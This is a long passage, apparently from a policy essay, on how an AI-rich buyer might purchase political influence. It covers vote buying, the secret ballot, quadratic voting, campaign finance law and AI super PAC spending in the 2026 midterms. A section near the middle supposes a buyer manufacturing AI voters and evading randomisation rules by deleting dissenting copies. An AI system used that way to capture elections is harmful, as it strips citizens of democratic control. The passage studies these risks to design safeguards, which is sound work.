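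Courts can also cancel the purchase. In the example, the firm would then lose its $30 million gain if caught. But with a one-in-five chance of being caught, it would still expect to make 0.8 × $30 million − 0.2 × $1 million = $23.8 million. Cancellation works much better if the buyer has to reveal itself to use what it bought. Suppose the $30 million comes from ten years of control at $3 million a year, and the firm's votes at company meetings are certain to expose it within two years. It can then gain at most $6 million, so any fine above that will deter it. Courts can't reverse the purchase of a kidney, because they can't order a patient to give one back.

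Prison takes time instead of money, so a rich person can't treat it as a fee the way they can a fine. But a rich person can pay someone else to take the risk. Rosenbaum, a kidney broker, went to prison, while prosecutors did not charge the patients who bought the kidneys. A company or an AI system can't go to prison, so the law would have to hold particular managers responsible.

Disqualification may be a better penalty for a large firm. The state could bar an offender from owning any water company, or from connecting new data centres to the grid for five years. Firms that planned to build more would lose more. However, a large firm would know that a government might be reluctant to disqualify it if the government relied on it for jobs, tax revenue or computing.

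## Votes

Most countries already forbid the sale of votes, so this ban has a longer record than any other that would restrain an AI-rich buyer, but the reasons for it are still disputed. In the United States, federal law and every state forbid buying votes, but in *Vote Buying*, the legal scholar Richard Hasen (2000) argues that the usual justifications rest on debatable assumptions. He examines three: that a vote market would give the rich more power than the poor, that it would be inefficient, and that individuals have no right to transfer their votes.

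### Whether people should be free to sell their votes

*Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth* (Archer, Engelen and Ivanković, 2017) sets out and rejects the philosopher Christopher Freiman's case against the ban on vote selling, which consists of four arguments. First, a sale leaves buyer and seller better off by their own judgement. Second, citizens may already stay at home, vote selfishly or vote on a whim, so it seems odd to forbid them to sell their votes. Third, legislators routinely swap votes on each other's bills. Fourth, a market would reflect how much people care about the result. If 50.01% of voters slightly prefer candidate A and 49.99% strongly prefer B, B's supporters could buy enough votes to win.

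That last argument works only if what people will pay shows how much they care. A tenant facing eviction may care enormously about a rent law but have only $50 to spend on it, while a landlord with a mild preference can spend $50,000. The argument from mutual benefit leaves out the others who have to live with the result. Freiman replies that persuading voters can harm bystanders too, and nobody bans persuasion. But payment can win votes for a policy the voters would hate, whereas a persuader has to make them want it.

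Jason Brennan, whose general defence of markets came up earlier, thinks it isn't wrong to pay people to vote as they should anyway, after careful thought and for the common good. The legal scholar Ilya Somin agrees with most of Brennan's book but not with this claim. In Cato Unbound's *Markets with Just a Few Limits* (2015), Somin accepts that a civic group might improve elections by paying people to make better decisions. But in practice buyers have nearly always wanted votes for their own benefit. A law allowing only the good purchases would require officials to define a good reason for voting, and Somin wouldn't trust any real government to do that fairly. He adds that voters, like jurors, decide for strangers who can't reject the result and look for a better offer.

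The philosopher James Stacey Taylor doesn't advocate vote markets but thinks rules could stop the rich from dominating one. He would set the price of each vote in proportion to the seller's wealth, so that the poor are no more tempted to sell than the rich, and require buyers to buy votes in packages that match the society's mix of classes. Archer and colleagues work through his example of 30 poor people with $10,000 each, 60 middle-class people with $500,000 each and 10 rich people with $100 million each. Their votes cost $1, $50 and $10,000 respectively. A package of three poor votes, six middle-class votes and one rich vote therefore costs $10,303, more than a poor person owns. One rich person could buy all the society's votes, in ten packages, for $103,030, or about 0.1% of their fortune.

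Taylor also requires at least two competing buyers with equal budgets. Archer and colleagues reply that a party of the poor would struggle to match the others' funds. A low cap on budgets would solve this, but the market would then be too small to deliver much of what Freiman promises.

*Vote Markets, Democracy and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that legalising a market in votes could be wrong even if it is permissible for a poor person to sell their vote.

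### Charging more for each extra vote

Quadratic voting is a vote market designed to be hard for the rich to dominate. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl propose it for public decisions in *Voting Squared* (2015). Citizens buy votes from the state, and *n* votes cost *n*² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. The state then returns the money to citizens in equal shares.

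The price of one more vote rises steadily, because the *n*th vote costs *n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1 dollars. Someone who thinks an extra vote is worth $9 stops at five votes, and someone who thinks it is worth $19 stops at ten. People who care roughly twice as much therefore buy roughly twice as many votes. This makes the scheme attractive to anyone persuaded by Freiman's point about strong preferences.

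Large fortunes also buy fewer votes per dollar when the price in dollars is the square of the number of votes. A person with $100 can buy ten votes and a person with $10,000 can buy a hundred, so 100 times the budget brings only 10 times the votes. If a million citizens bought one vote each, a single buyer would have to pay $1 trillion to match them.

The protection disappears if the buyer can pay other people to vote. Each of them could buy a second vote for $3, so the buyer could get a million extra votes by giving a million people $3 each, plus something for their trouble. That would cost a few million dollars instead of $1 trillion. Quadratic voting therefore needs a ban on private vote buying at least as much as ordinary elections do. Wealth also keeps some influence unless voters use equal budgets of non-transferable points. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used such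 budgets in 2019, when each had 100 tokens to spend on ranking the party's spending bills.

### Why a secret ballot puts off buyers

A buyer who pays $100 for a vote wants to know that the seller delivered it. With a secret ballot, the seller can take the money, vote as they always meant to and lie about it. If the buyer offers to pay afterwards, the seller can't prove how they voted. The deal fails because neither side can rely on the other, even if the police never find out about it.

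Ballot secrecy has to be compulsory to prevent vote buying and coercion. If voters could choose to show their ballots, a buyer would pay only those who did, and an employer could treat anyone who kept a ballot private as disloyal. The law therefore stops voters from doing something many might like to do for money, as a market ban does.

Governments were slow to provide real secrecy. Australia introduced the modern secret ballot in 1856, with one official paper listing all the candidates. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) describes how ballots worked in Germany and France. German parties often printed their own, so a poor man might be able to get one only for the squire's candidate. French ballots differed subtly in size, colour or thickness, which let officials work out how someone had voted and tell his landlord.

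Chile kept party ballots until 1958, and a voter had to ask for the one he wanted. Many farm workers were *inquilinos*, who lived on a landowner's estate under a long-term arrangement. They were better off than migrant labourers, so landlords could control their votes by threatening to evict them. Baland and Robinson argue that this made it cheaper for a party to buy votes in bulk from landlords than one at a time from independent voters.

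Baland and Robinson compared municipalities in the elections of 1957 and 1965, before and after the 1958 reform introduced a single official ballot. The vote for the right-wing parties that landowners traditionally supported fell by 16.2 percentage points where *inquilinos* were relatively few and by 30.3 points where they were numerous. The right was losing votes everywhere as the Christian Democrats grew, so the gap of 14.1 points is a better estimate of the effect of secrecy than either fall alone. It could still be too high if the new party appealed especially to *inquilinos*.

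Baland and Robinson estimate that political benefits to landowners accounted for a quarter of the value of Chilean land before the reform. People who bought an estate were evidently paying partly for control over its voters. An AI-rich buyer that became a region's main landlord or employer could gain the same kind of control without offering money for votes, and ballot secrecy protects against that too.

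### Paying people to stay at home

The secret ballot hides how people vote, but not whether they vote. Cox and Kousser (1981), in *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, studied election figures and newspaper stories from New York State between 1870 and 1916. They found that after the state introduced the secret ballot, parties paid more of their rural opponents to stay home. A Democratic state chairman explained that under the new law a party couldn't see how a bribed man voted, but if the man stayed at home, "you know you have got the worth of your money".

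*Varieties of Clientelism* (Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter, 2014) shows how ballot secrecy can lead a party to pay opponents to stay at home instead of paying them to switch sides. An opponent who switches is worth two votes, because the other party loses one and the paying party gains one, while an opponent who stays at home is worth only one. Suppose switching costs $40 a person and staying at home costs $30. With open voting, paying people to switch is cheaper, at $20 per vote of advantage. If secrecy lets half of the bribed voters break their promise to switch, that price doubles to $40, and paying people to stay at home becomes cheaper.

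Parties can also pay their own supporters to turn out. In the 2004 US election, five Democratic operatives in East St. Louis offered poor residents cigarettes, beer, medicine or $5 to $10 to go to the polls, and a court convicted them. Gans-Morse and colleagues expect ballot secrecy to increase this practice too.

Compulsory voting makes it harder to pay people to stay home, but it also brings people with weak opinions to the polls, and their votes are cheap to buy. Gans-Morse and colleagues cite a survey across the Americas in which 10.9% of people in countries with compulsory voting said someone had offered them benefits for their vote at least sometimes, compared with 5.3% where voting was optional. The two groups of countries differ in many other ways, but an experiment in Peru also suggests that compulsory voting increases vote buying. Telling people about a cut in the fine for not voting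 reduced vote buying by about 20%.

Historians and economists have also tried to estimate the size of the American vote market from the fall in turnout after states adopted the secret ballot. Heckelman (1995), in *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, attributes 7 percentage points of the fall to secrecy, on the theory that many people had voted mainly for the money. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015) casts doubt on this, finding that turnout fell in states that grouped candidates by office on the new ballot, which made voting more complicated, but not in states that grouped them by party. Both kinds of ballot were secret, so the drop in turnout is a poor measure of how many votes parties had been buying.

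The secret ballot may not be the only reason vote buying declined. Aidt and Jensen (2012), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, argue that rising incomes, education and the growth of cities had already made votes too expensive to buy, which cleared the way for reform. If they are right, prosperity has helped protect voters, but it would protect them less against a buyer whose fortune had grown much faster than their wages.

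### How common vote buying remains

People are reluctant to admit that they sold a vote, or even that someone tried to buy it. Gonzalez-Ocantos, Kiewiet de Jonge and colleagues (2012), in *Vote Buying and Social Desirability Bias*, avoided this problem by using a list experiment after Nicaragua's 2008 municipal elections. Interviewers read one group a list of ordinary campaign activities and asked how many, but not which, they had experienced. A second group, chosen at random, heard the same list with one added item, being offered a gift or favour for their vote. If the first group reported an average of 2.00 activities and the second 2.24, about 24% of the second group must have received such an offer.

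Based on a list experiment, an estimated 24% of registered voters in Nicaragua were offered something for their vote. Only about 2% admitted to an offer when interviewers asked directly. However, Kao and Lust, in *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying*, found that respondents in three countries often revealed their answers to individual items, which the list is meant to conceal. List experiments probably give better estimates than direct questions, but the exact figures are unreliable.

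Nicaragua has a secret ballot, so its buyers were apparently willing to pay without proof of how people voted. Some were probably rewarding loyal supporters or paying for turnout. Others may have relied on voters' sense of obligation, or on their fear that the party would find out. Legal secrecy doesn't help voters who don't believe in it. *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* reports that even in the United States, people who had never voted were especially likely to doubt that ballots were private, and that letters explaining the protections made them more likely to vote.

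### Teaching voters to refuse, or to break the deal

Three field experiments tested whether a campaign could weaken the obligation that vote buyers rely on. During the 2006 presidential election in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off West Africa, the economist Pedro Vicente studied a campaign that distributed leaflets against vote buying in randomly chosen areas. Residents of those areas reported that money had less influence on how people voted. Turnout fell, and the incumbent did better at the challenger's expense.

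*Combating Vote Selling* describes an experiment in Sorsogon City, in the Philippines, in which researchers asked some voters to promise to take no money for their votes and others to promise to vote by their conscience even if they took it. Because the researchers couldn't observe vote selling directly, they counted people who said they had voted for someone other than the candidate they had rated highest a few weeks earlier. *Temptation in Vote Selling*, the final version of the study by Hicken, Leider and colleagues, found that the promise to refuse money cut this switching by about 11 percentage points in the race with the smallest payments. The effect was smaller where candidates paid more, and the promise to vote by conscience was less effective than the promise to refuse money. People who had made a promise may also have been more reluctant to admit breaking it.

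The Ugandan campaign was far larger, reaching about half a million voters in more than 1,400 villages. Christopher Blattman and colleagues studied its effects in the 2016 elections. Candidates offered as many gifts as before, but votes moved from well-funded incumbents, who did most of the buying, to poorer challengers, because some villagers took the gifts and voted as they pleased.

The campaign in São Tomé helped an incumbent and the one in Uganda hurt incumbents, which makes sense if each campaign weakened the side that gained more from buying votes. Taking the money and voting freely worked better in Uganda than in Sorsogon City, perhaps because whole villages changed their view of what they owed in return for a gift. Without a secret ballot, though, villagers who took a gift and voted for someone else would have had to answer for it.

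The Philippine result is less encouraging when buyers are very rich. If a promise to refuse holds for a small bribe but fails for a larger one, an AI-rich buyer can pay the larger one. Secrecy doesn't weaken in the same way, because paying more doesn't help a buyer verify a secret vote.

### Postal ballots and photographs

New ways of voting can let vote sellers prove how they voted, which the voting booth was meant to prevent. A postal voter can fill in the ballot at home while the buyer watches, then hand over the envelope. Inside a polling station, a voter can photograph the ballot with a phone. Gans-Morse and colleagues mention Italian parties that lent voters camera phones, and Philippine parties that gave them carbon paper to copy their ballots.

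Bans on photographing ballots have faced free-speech challenges in the United States. New Hampshire made it illegal to publish a photograph of a completed ballot, but a federal appeals court struck down the law in 2016 because the state couldn't show that anyone was using such pictures to buy votes. A photograph is also imperfect proof of how someone voted, because the voter may be able to spoil the ballot afterwards and ask for another, and AI tools can now produce a convincing fake.

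Letting people change their vote is a better defence against vote buying than banning cameras. Estonians who vote online can vote again as often as they like during the voting period, and only the last vote counts. They can also cancel their online vote by voting on paper. A buyer who watches someone vote therefore can't be sure that vote will count. Postal voters could have the same protection if voting later at a polling station replaced their posted ballot.

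### Musk's payments to registered voters

A buyer can also pay for something close to a vote. In October 2024, Elon Musk's political group America PAC offered $1 million a day to people who signed a petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms. Only registered voters in seven swing states could take part. The group also paid smaller amounts for each signature and referral, up to $100 in Pennsylvania.

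Federal law forbids paying people to register or to vote. Election Judgments, a guide to American election law, explains that a payment is illegal if its purpose is to induce or reward an act needed to cast a ballot, so a free ride to the polls is allowed. Musk was paying people to sign a petition, but anyone unregistered had to register before signing. Philadelphia's district attorney sued under state law, calling the offer an illegal lottery. Lawyers for Musk's America PAC answered that it had picked the winners as spokespeople instead of drawing them at random. The day before the election, a judge refused to stop the payments. In August 2025, a federal judge in Texas allowed a petition signer to proceed with a lawsuit claiming that Musk had misled people about how he chose the winners.

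Musk repeated the tactic before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2025. He first said he would give $1 million each to two people who had voted, then changed the offer to people who would act as spokespeople for a petition against "activist judges". The state's attorney general sued. Two lower courts refused to intervene, and the state Supreme Court declined to take the case shortly before Musk handed over the cheques. The candidate he backed lost by about ten percentage points. Hasen notes on his Election Law Blog that paying people to vote is illegal nationwide if a federal candidate is on the ballot, but Wisconsin's voters were choosing a state judge.

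These rulings didn't settle whether such payments amount to buying registrations or votes, but they show how little time courts have before an election. A buyer who can risk a later penalty may complete the purchase before any judge considers it properly, though the Wisconsin result shows that the purchase may still fail.

### Where the secret ballot stops helping

The result is public even when each ballot is secret, so a rich buyer could pay for the result. Suppose it promised $1,000 to every adult in a US congressional district if its candidate won. A district has about 600,000 adults, so the buyer would owe $600 million if the candidate won and nothing if the candidate lost. As with the bribes for pivotal votes described earlier, paying only for the outcome is the more expensive method, but no one has to prove how they voted.

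Criminal law has to prevent large-scale vote-buying, and it can, because nobody can make a secret offer to 600,000 people. The line between legal and illegal offers is still awkward, since a candidate may promise every voter a larger payment from public funds. The Washington Post's *Yes, Vote-Buying Is Illegal. But Why?* (2021) cites the legal scholar Pamela Karlan's remark that candidates may buy votes wholesale but not retail. Opponents can at least answer a public promise, and the winner needs a legislature to fund it. A private buyer with enough money can pay voters without legislative approval or taxpayers' money.

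Neither protection applies to votes that come with property. In 1973 the US Supreme Court upheld a California water district's rules, which let only landowners vote and weighted their votes by the value of their land. One farming company had enough votes to choose most of the board. Anyone could have bought that control legally by buying the company.

The ban on buying votes has worked well against buyers who need proof of each vote, more because of the secret ballot than the penalties. It has worked less well where parties can pay people to vote or stay home, or where voters doubt that their ballots are private. Penalties matter more against a very rich buyer, who can afford public offers that smaller buyers can't. Those offers are easy to detect, so the law needs a court that can stop them within days.

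### Voters that a buyer could make

The secret ballot discourages vote buying because a bribed voter might vote the other way, but it would be no use against a buyer who could create voters by copying an AI system with the right opinions. No country lets AI systems vote. If one did, buying computing power could become a way of buying votes, as Goldstein and Salib warn, because copying an AI is cheap. Raising a human voter takes years and a great deal of money, and parents have little control over how their children eventually vote.

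The proposed cap on the AI share of the vote would limit the damage but not remove it. Suppose humans cast 90% of the votes and split 52 to 48 in favour of candidate A. A then has 46.8% of the total vote and B has 43.2%. A buyer who has created nine-tenths of the AI voters can give B another 9 percentage points, so B wins with 52.2% even if all the remaining AIs vote for A.

Goldstein and Salib also mention limits on AI reproduction, or a rule that each new AI must differ randomly in its political views. Random variation would help a great deal if it were genuine. A million AIs that each chose between two candidates at random would typically give one of them a lead of only about a thousand votes, compared with a million if the AIs were identical copies. However, a buyer could get around the rule by creating ten million AIs, keeping the ones that agreed with it and deleting the rest before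 registration. An election authority would therefore have to supervise how companies make and delete AI systems, as well as who votes.

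## Election spending

A buyer who is barred from paying voters can still pay for most of what they see and hear before they vote. In the water town, the firm could obey a ban on vote buying and spend $1 million on leaflets, canvassers and advertisements for its thirty-year supply contract. That is $1,000 per household, none of which goes to the households themselves. Opponents with $5,000 in total would struggle to respond. The secret ballot doesn't help either, because it stops buyers from checking how people voted, and the firm has no deal with voters that it would need to check.

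More than half of the world's democracies limit what candidates may spend, and some also ban political advertising on television. The United States lets anyone spend without limit if they act independently of a candidate.

### How US law came to protect spending

In 1974 Congress capped both gifts to candidates and spending on campaigns. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court kept the caps on gifts but struck down those on spending. It reasoned that a large gift can be made in exchange for political favors, whereas a person who buys an advertisement without consulting the candidate is exercising free speech. The Court also rejected the argument that the government may restrict some people's speech so that other people's counts for more, which is close to the main argument for restraining an AI-rich buyer.

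*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) gave corporations and unions the same freedom to spend. A few months later, an appeals court allowed groups that only spend independently, now called super PACs, to accept gifts of any size. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but a donor can stay anonymous by giving through a nonprofit, as TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026) explains. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, reports that over 80% of what billionaires spent on the 2024 elections went through channels that were illegal before *Citizens United*.

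Later rulings removed more limits. In 2011 the Court ended an Arizona scheme that gave public money to candidates with less funding, and in 2014 it ended a cap on one person's total donations, according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026). On June 30, 2026, it ruled 6–3 that parties may spend as much as they like in coordination with their candidates.

The reasoning in the 2026 case matters more to an AI-rich buyer than the result. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent corruption, which here means money in exchange for official action, or the appearance of corruption. Preventing "undue influence" on an officeholder is not a sufficient reason. In the 2026 elections, a person could give a candidate $3,500 for the primary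 and another $3,500 for the general election, but could spend $100 million on independent advertisements for that candidate. Nobody has broken the law if the winner then votes as the spender hoped, out of gratitude or fear.

### Taking the power to spend away from corporations

In 2026, two states tried a new approach, redefining what a corporation can do instead of regulating what it says. Hawaii's law, *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026), is based on the principle that corporations exist only because the state creates them and have only the powers it grants. From July 1, 2027, those powers will not include spending money on candidates, parties or ballot questions.

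The law also applies to companies incorporated elsewhere that spend on Hawaii's elections, since local firms could otherwise avoid it by incorporating in another state. If a court strikes down that clause, the whole law lapses, so it can't end up restricting only Hawaiian companies.

Montana's voters approved a similar measure, Initiative 194, in November with 65% of the vote. Opponents sued 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result (Mabie, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). The plaintiffs include nonprofit corporations and the state Republican Party, which often benefits from corporations' independent spending (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). Montana's attorney general won't defend the measure (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*), and by November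 20 its sponsors had asked to defend it themselves (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). The LobbyComply Blog lists related proposals in Arizona, Kansas and Oklahoma.

The dispute is about whether a state can withhold a power that the Constitution protects as a right. Hawaii's legislature points out that federal courts have let Congress bar charities from campaigning as a condition of their tax exemption. But a company can hardly give up being a company, whereas a charity can give up its tax exemption and remain an organisation. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down Montana's previous ban on corporate election spending, which dated from 1912. Courts may well strike down the new laws too.

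If laws like Hawaii's survive, they would restrain an AI-run company without anyone having to define AI, because every company is an artificial person. They would restrain rich humans much less. Hawaii's law does not limit the rights of natural persons, so a founder could take money out of the company, pay the tax and buy the advertisements personally. The law also exempts news stories and editorials, unless a candidate, party or political committee controls the outlet. An AI company that bought a newspaper could presumably use its editorials to support candidates.

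### What spending limits change

*Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) studies a Brazilian reform that capped spending on campaigns for mayor. The cap jumped at a threshold, which let the researchers compare similar towns with stricter and looser limits. Stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy and relied less on their own money, and sitting mayors won re-election less often. The researchers found no significant improvement in education or health in the short run.

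An 1883 Act capped candidates' spending in each British constituency at a fixed sum plus an amount per voter, with higher rates in rural counties than in towns. Parliament later cut the county rates by more than the town rates. In *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, Fouirnaies (2016) compared how elections changed in the two kinds of constituency after these cuts, using the spending accounts of over 58,000 candidates between 1885 and 2010.

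For each £100,000 increase in the spending cap, in 2018 prices, the average campaign cost £43,000 more, about 0.3 fewer candidates ran, and sitting members' share of the vote rose by around 15 percentage points. The average cap was only about £38,000, so a £10,000 increase is more realistic. If the effects are proportional, that would raise sitting members' share by about 1.5 points. Upper-class candidates also seemed to gain from looser limits, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

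The reforms weren't random. Parliament cut the county rates partly because rural transport had improved, and better transport might itself have changed elections. The results held when Fouirnaies allowed for separate trends in counties and towns. The published version, *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (Fouirnaies, 2020), extends the data to 2019 and again finds that looser limits reduce competition and help sitting members.

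Limits have also helped keep British campaigns cheap. Total spending by candidates fell from as much as 20,000 times the average income in the nineteenth century to about 500 times in recent years, according to CEPR, a network of economists.

A cap on money does less to restrain people with other ways to campaign. Cammett, Novaes and Tuñón, in *Special Interest Trade-offs*, find that Brazil's limits helped a party with close ties to evangelical churches, which already had local members who could mobilise voters. The model that Fouirnaies tests, which comes from an earlier version of the Brazilian study, allows for this. A candidate's chance of winning is their share of all the campaigning:

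*chance of winning = own campaigning ÷ everyone's campaigning*

In the model, candidates can campaign through spending that the cap covers and through informal efforts outside it, which are less effective. Suppose a rich candidate would spend £150,000 and a poor one £50,000. Without a cap, the rich candidate has a 75% chance of winning. With a £50,000 cap, each has a 50% chance if neither makes informal efforts. But if the rich candidate puts the other £100,000 into informal efforts that are half as effective, this has the same effect as another £50,000 of capped spending, and the rich candidate's chance rises to 67%.

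If the informal efforts were as effective as official spending, the chance would be 75% again and the cap would have achieved nothing. AI could bring this about, for example if a company lent a candidate thousands of AI agents to talk to voters, at almost no cost to itself. A cap would then have to count such help at what a rival would pay for it, and cover outside groups as well as candidates.

### What happened when US states lost their limits

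*Citizens United* provided a test in the opposite direction by forcing 24 states to drop their bans or caps on independent spending by corporations and unions. The other 26 had no such limits. In *Money Talks*, Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2012) compared the two groups before and after the ruling, using 31,080 state legislative races from 2000 to 2010. Republicans' chance of winning rose by about two percentage points more in the states that lost their limits.

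The published study, *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016), estimates that lifting spending limits raised Republicans' chances of winning state lower-house races by about four percentage points, and by ten or more in several states. In a chamber with 100 evenly matched seats, four points would mean about four extra seats, which can be enough to change the majority. Republicans did very well across the country in 2010. Comparing states that had limits with states that didn't removes a national swing, but the early estimate could still be too high if the swing was stronger in the states that had limits.

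Winning control of a state legislature can be cheap. In North Carolina, outside groups spent $2.6 million on the 2010 state elections. Three groups connected with Art Pope, who ran a chain of discount stores, accounted for 72% of that, and the chain funded one of them directly. Republicans won 20 of the 27 races that the three groups targeted and took control of both chambers. Republicans might have won many of those seats anyway, but an AI-rich buyer could easily afford the three groups' spending, which was less than $2 million.

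### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 congressional elections were the first large test of AI money. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Reports of $250 million combine AI and cryptocurrency groups, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that about $170 million of that came from crypto.

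Most of the AI money came through two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm owns part of OpenAI, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money isn't used on elections, though such a gift may free other donors' money for campaigns.

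The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-sponsored a law requiring AI companies to report safety incidents and publish their safeguards. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Other groups also backed him, including one launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen that spent $3.3 million, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

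Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another co-sponsor of the law. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, argues that neither side got what it wanted. Public First's candidate lost, and Leading the Future saw the seat go to someone with much the same plans for AI. Voters hadn't rejected big money altogether, since a $10 million contribution from the billionaire Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher, the favourite.

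Most of the AI money spent on competitive general elections backed losing candidates. The table lists some of the larger examples, mainly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. It excludes crypto money.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
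| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary, from Public First | Marques won the primary but lost the general election |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First | Evans lost |

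Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. But Democrats won both the House and the Senate that night, so many of these candidates would probably have lost no matter who paid for their ads. The Colorado result is also hard to credit to Public First's spending, because it opposed a Republican in a good year for Democrats.

### Whether the money failed

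These results may show that money buys little when voters can see where it comes from and dislike the source. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and on election night voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In New York, Lasher used his victory speech to tell both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. In October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

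An older puzzle suggests the same conclusion. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies spend so little on elections if elections decide policies worth so much. The $16 billion spent on the 2024 federal elections was still only about 0.1% of what the federal government spent over the same two years. If a dollar of campaign money reliably bought even $2 of favourable policy, companies ought to spend far more.

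They concluded that campaign money mostly doesn't buy policy. Individuals supplied most of it, and gave because they liked taking part in politics. After accounting for differences between legislators and between their constituencies, the researchers found little relationship between donations and how legislators voted. That is reassuring, but they also found that people give more as their incomes rise, so an AI billionaire might spend huge sums on elections without expecting any return. The study also predates *Citizens United*, and Klumpp and colleagues point out that evidence on limited donations doesn't show what unlimited corporate spending would do.

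The other reading is that the money works where election results don't reveal it. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters can't rely on party labels and advertising may matter more. The two AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries, according to Sledge, and by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Crypto groups did better in primaries too. Of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners, according to White.

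Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on candidates who were almost certain to win. The money can't have changed many results, but new members of Congress may remember who helped them. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, backed the winner in all 74 of its safe races but only 10 of its 18 competitive ones. Counting wins in safe seats makes a group look more powerful than it is, which may be part of the reason for spending on them.

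Threats could be the cheapest method, since a threat that works costs nothing. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future wanted to show other politicians that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. Fouirnaies suggests a similar answer to the 2003 puzzle, that the threat of spending may shape elections even when nobody spends. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan developed the idea in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), comparing the donations we can see to the tip of an iceberg.

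Suppose 40 legislators privately favour a strict AI law, and an industry group has $20 million, enough to run a $10 million campaign against each of two legislators. If all 40 support the law openly, each has a 5% chance of becoming a target. If only one does, that legislator is certain to be a target. Each may therefore wait for the others, and the law may never reach a vote. The group then keeps its $20 million, and a researcher looking for a link between spending and policy finds none. The legislators are in much the same position as the households in the water town, who could all refuse if they trusted one another to do the same.

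The 2026 results are better evidence for the first reading, at least for general elections, but they provide little evidence about the second. They also make threats less credible, because a legislator has less reason to fear a group whose candidates keep losing. White makes this point about crypto. Fairshake took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, but Brown won a seat in 2026 despite $64 million of crypto money against him. Researchers would need to test the second reading by checking whether members of the new Congress who face difficult primaries avoid sponsoring AI laws they had earlier supported.

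Rivalry between AI companies also limited what either side could achieve in 2026. If the richest donors had agreed, Bores would have faced the $8.1 million with far less money behind him, or had the $15 million with nobody spending against him. Voters can't count on AI-rich buyers continuing to disagree, particularly about taxes on AI wealth.

The sums could also grow enormously. All the AI super PACs together spent $79 million in 2026, and Anthropic alone takes in that much revenue in about nine hours at its October rate. A buyer willing to spend 100 times as much would have $7.9 billion. More advertising would probably have less and less effect, since a voter who has ignored an advertisement fifty times is unlikely to be persuaded by it the next time. But more money would allow the buyer to threaten more legislators. A $10 million campaign in every House race and a third of the Senate would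 cost about $4.7 billion, so the buyer could threaten every member facing re-election at once. Acting together would then give the 40 legislators no safety.

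## Public office and regulatory authority

Elections fill only a small share of public posts. Judges, inspectors and commissioners make most of the decisions that affect a particular company, so a buyer whose candidates lose can still seek help from sitting officials. Modern law treats paying for that help as bribery, but for centuries European governments openly sold posts like these, and some of the arguments for doing so were respectable.

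### Judgeships for sale in France

Huang (2024), in *The Sale of Offices, Corruption, and Formalization*, traces France's system of venal offices, which the state sold, from 4,041 office-holders in 1515 to 46,047 in 1665 and around 70,000 in the decades before the Revolution. Most of the posts were judicial. Buyers needed legal training and the king's approval, and could later sell the post or leave it to a son. At first, a transfer was void if the seller died within 40 days, and the post went back to the king. From 1604, holders could remove that risk by paying a yearly tax of one-sixtieth of the post's value.

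William Doyle's history *Venality* (1996) describes kings who found it easier to sell privileges to the rich than to tax them. Each sale worked rather like a loan. The buyer paid a large sum at once and then received a small stipend, usually less than 1% of the price, along with status and privileges. In some years, sales supplied as much as 40% of the Crown's revenue. They also gave kings a reason to invent jobs to sell, and in 1552 Henry II created 540 useless ones in the courts.

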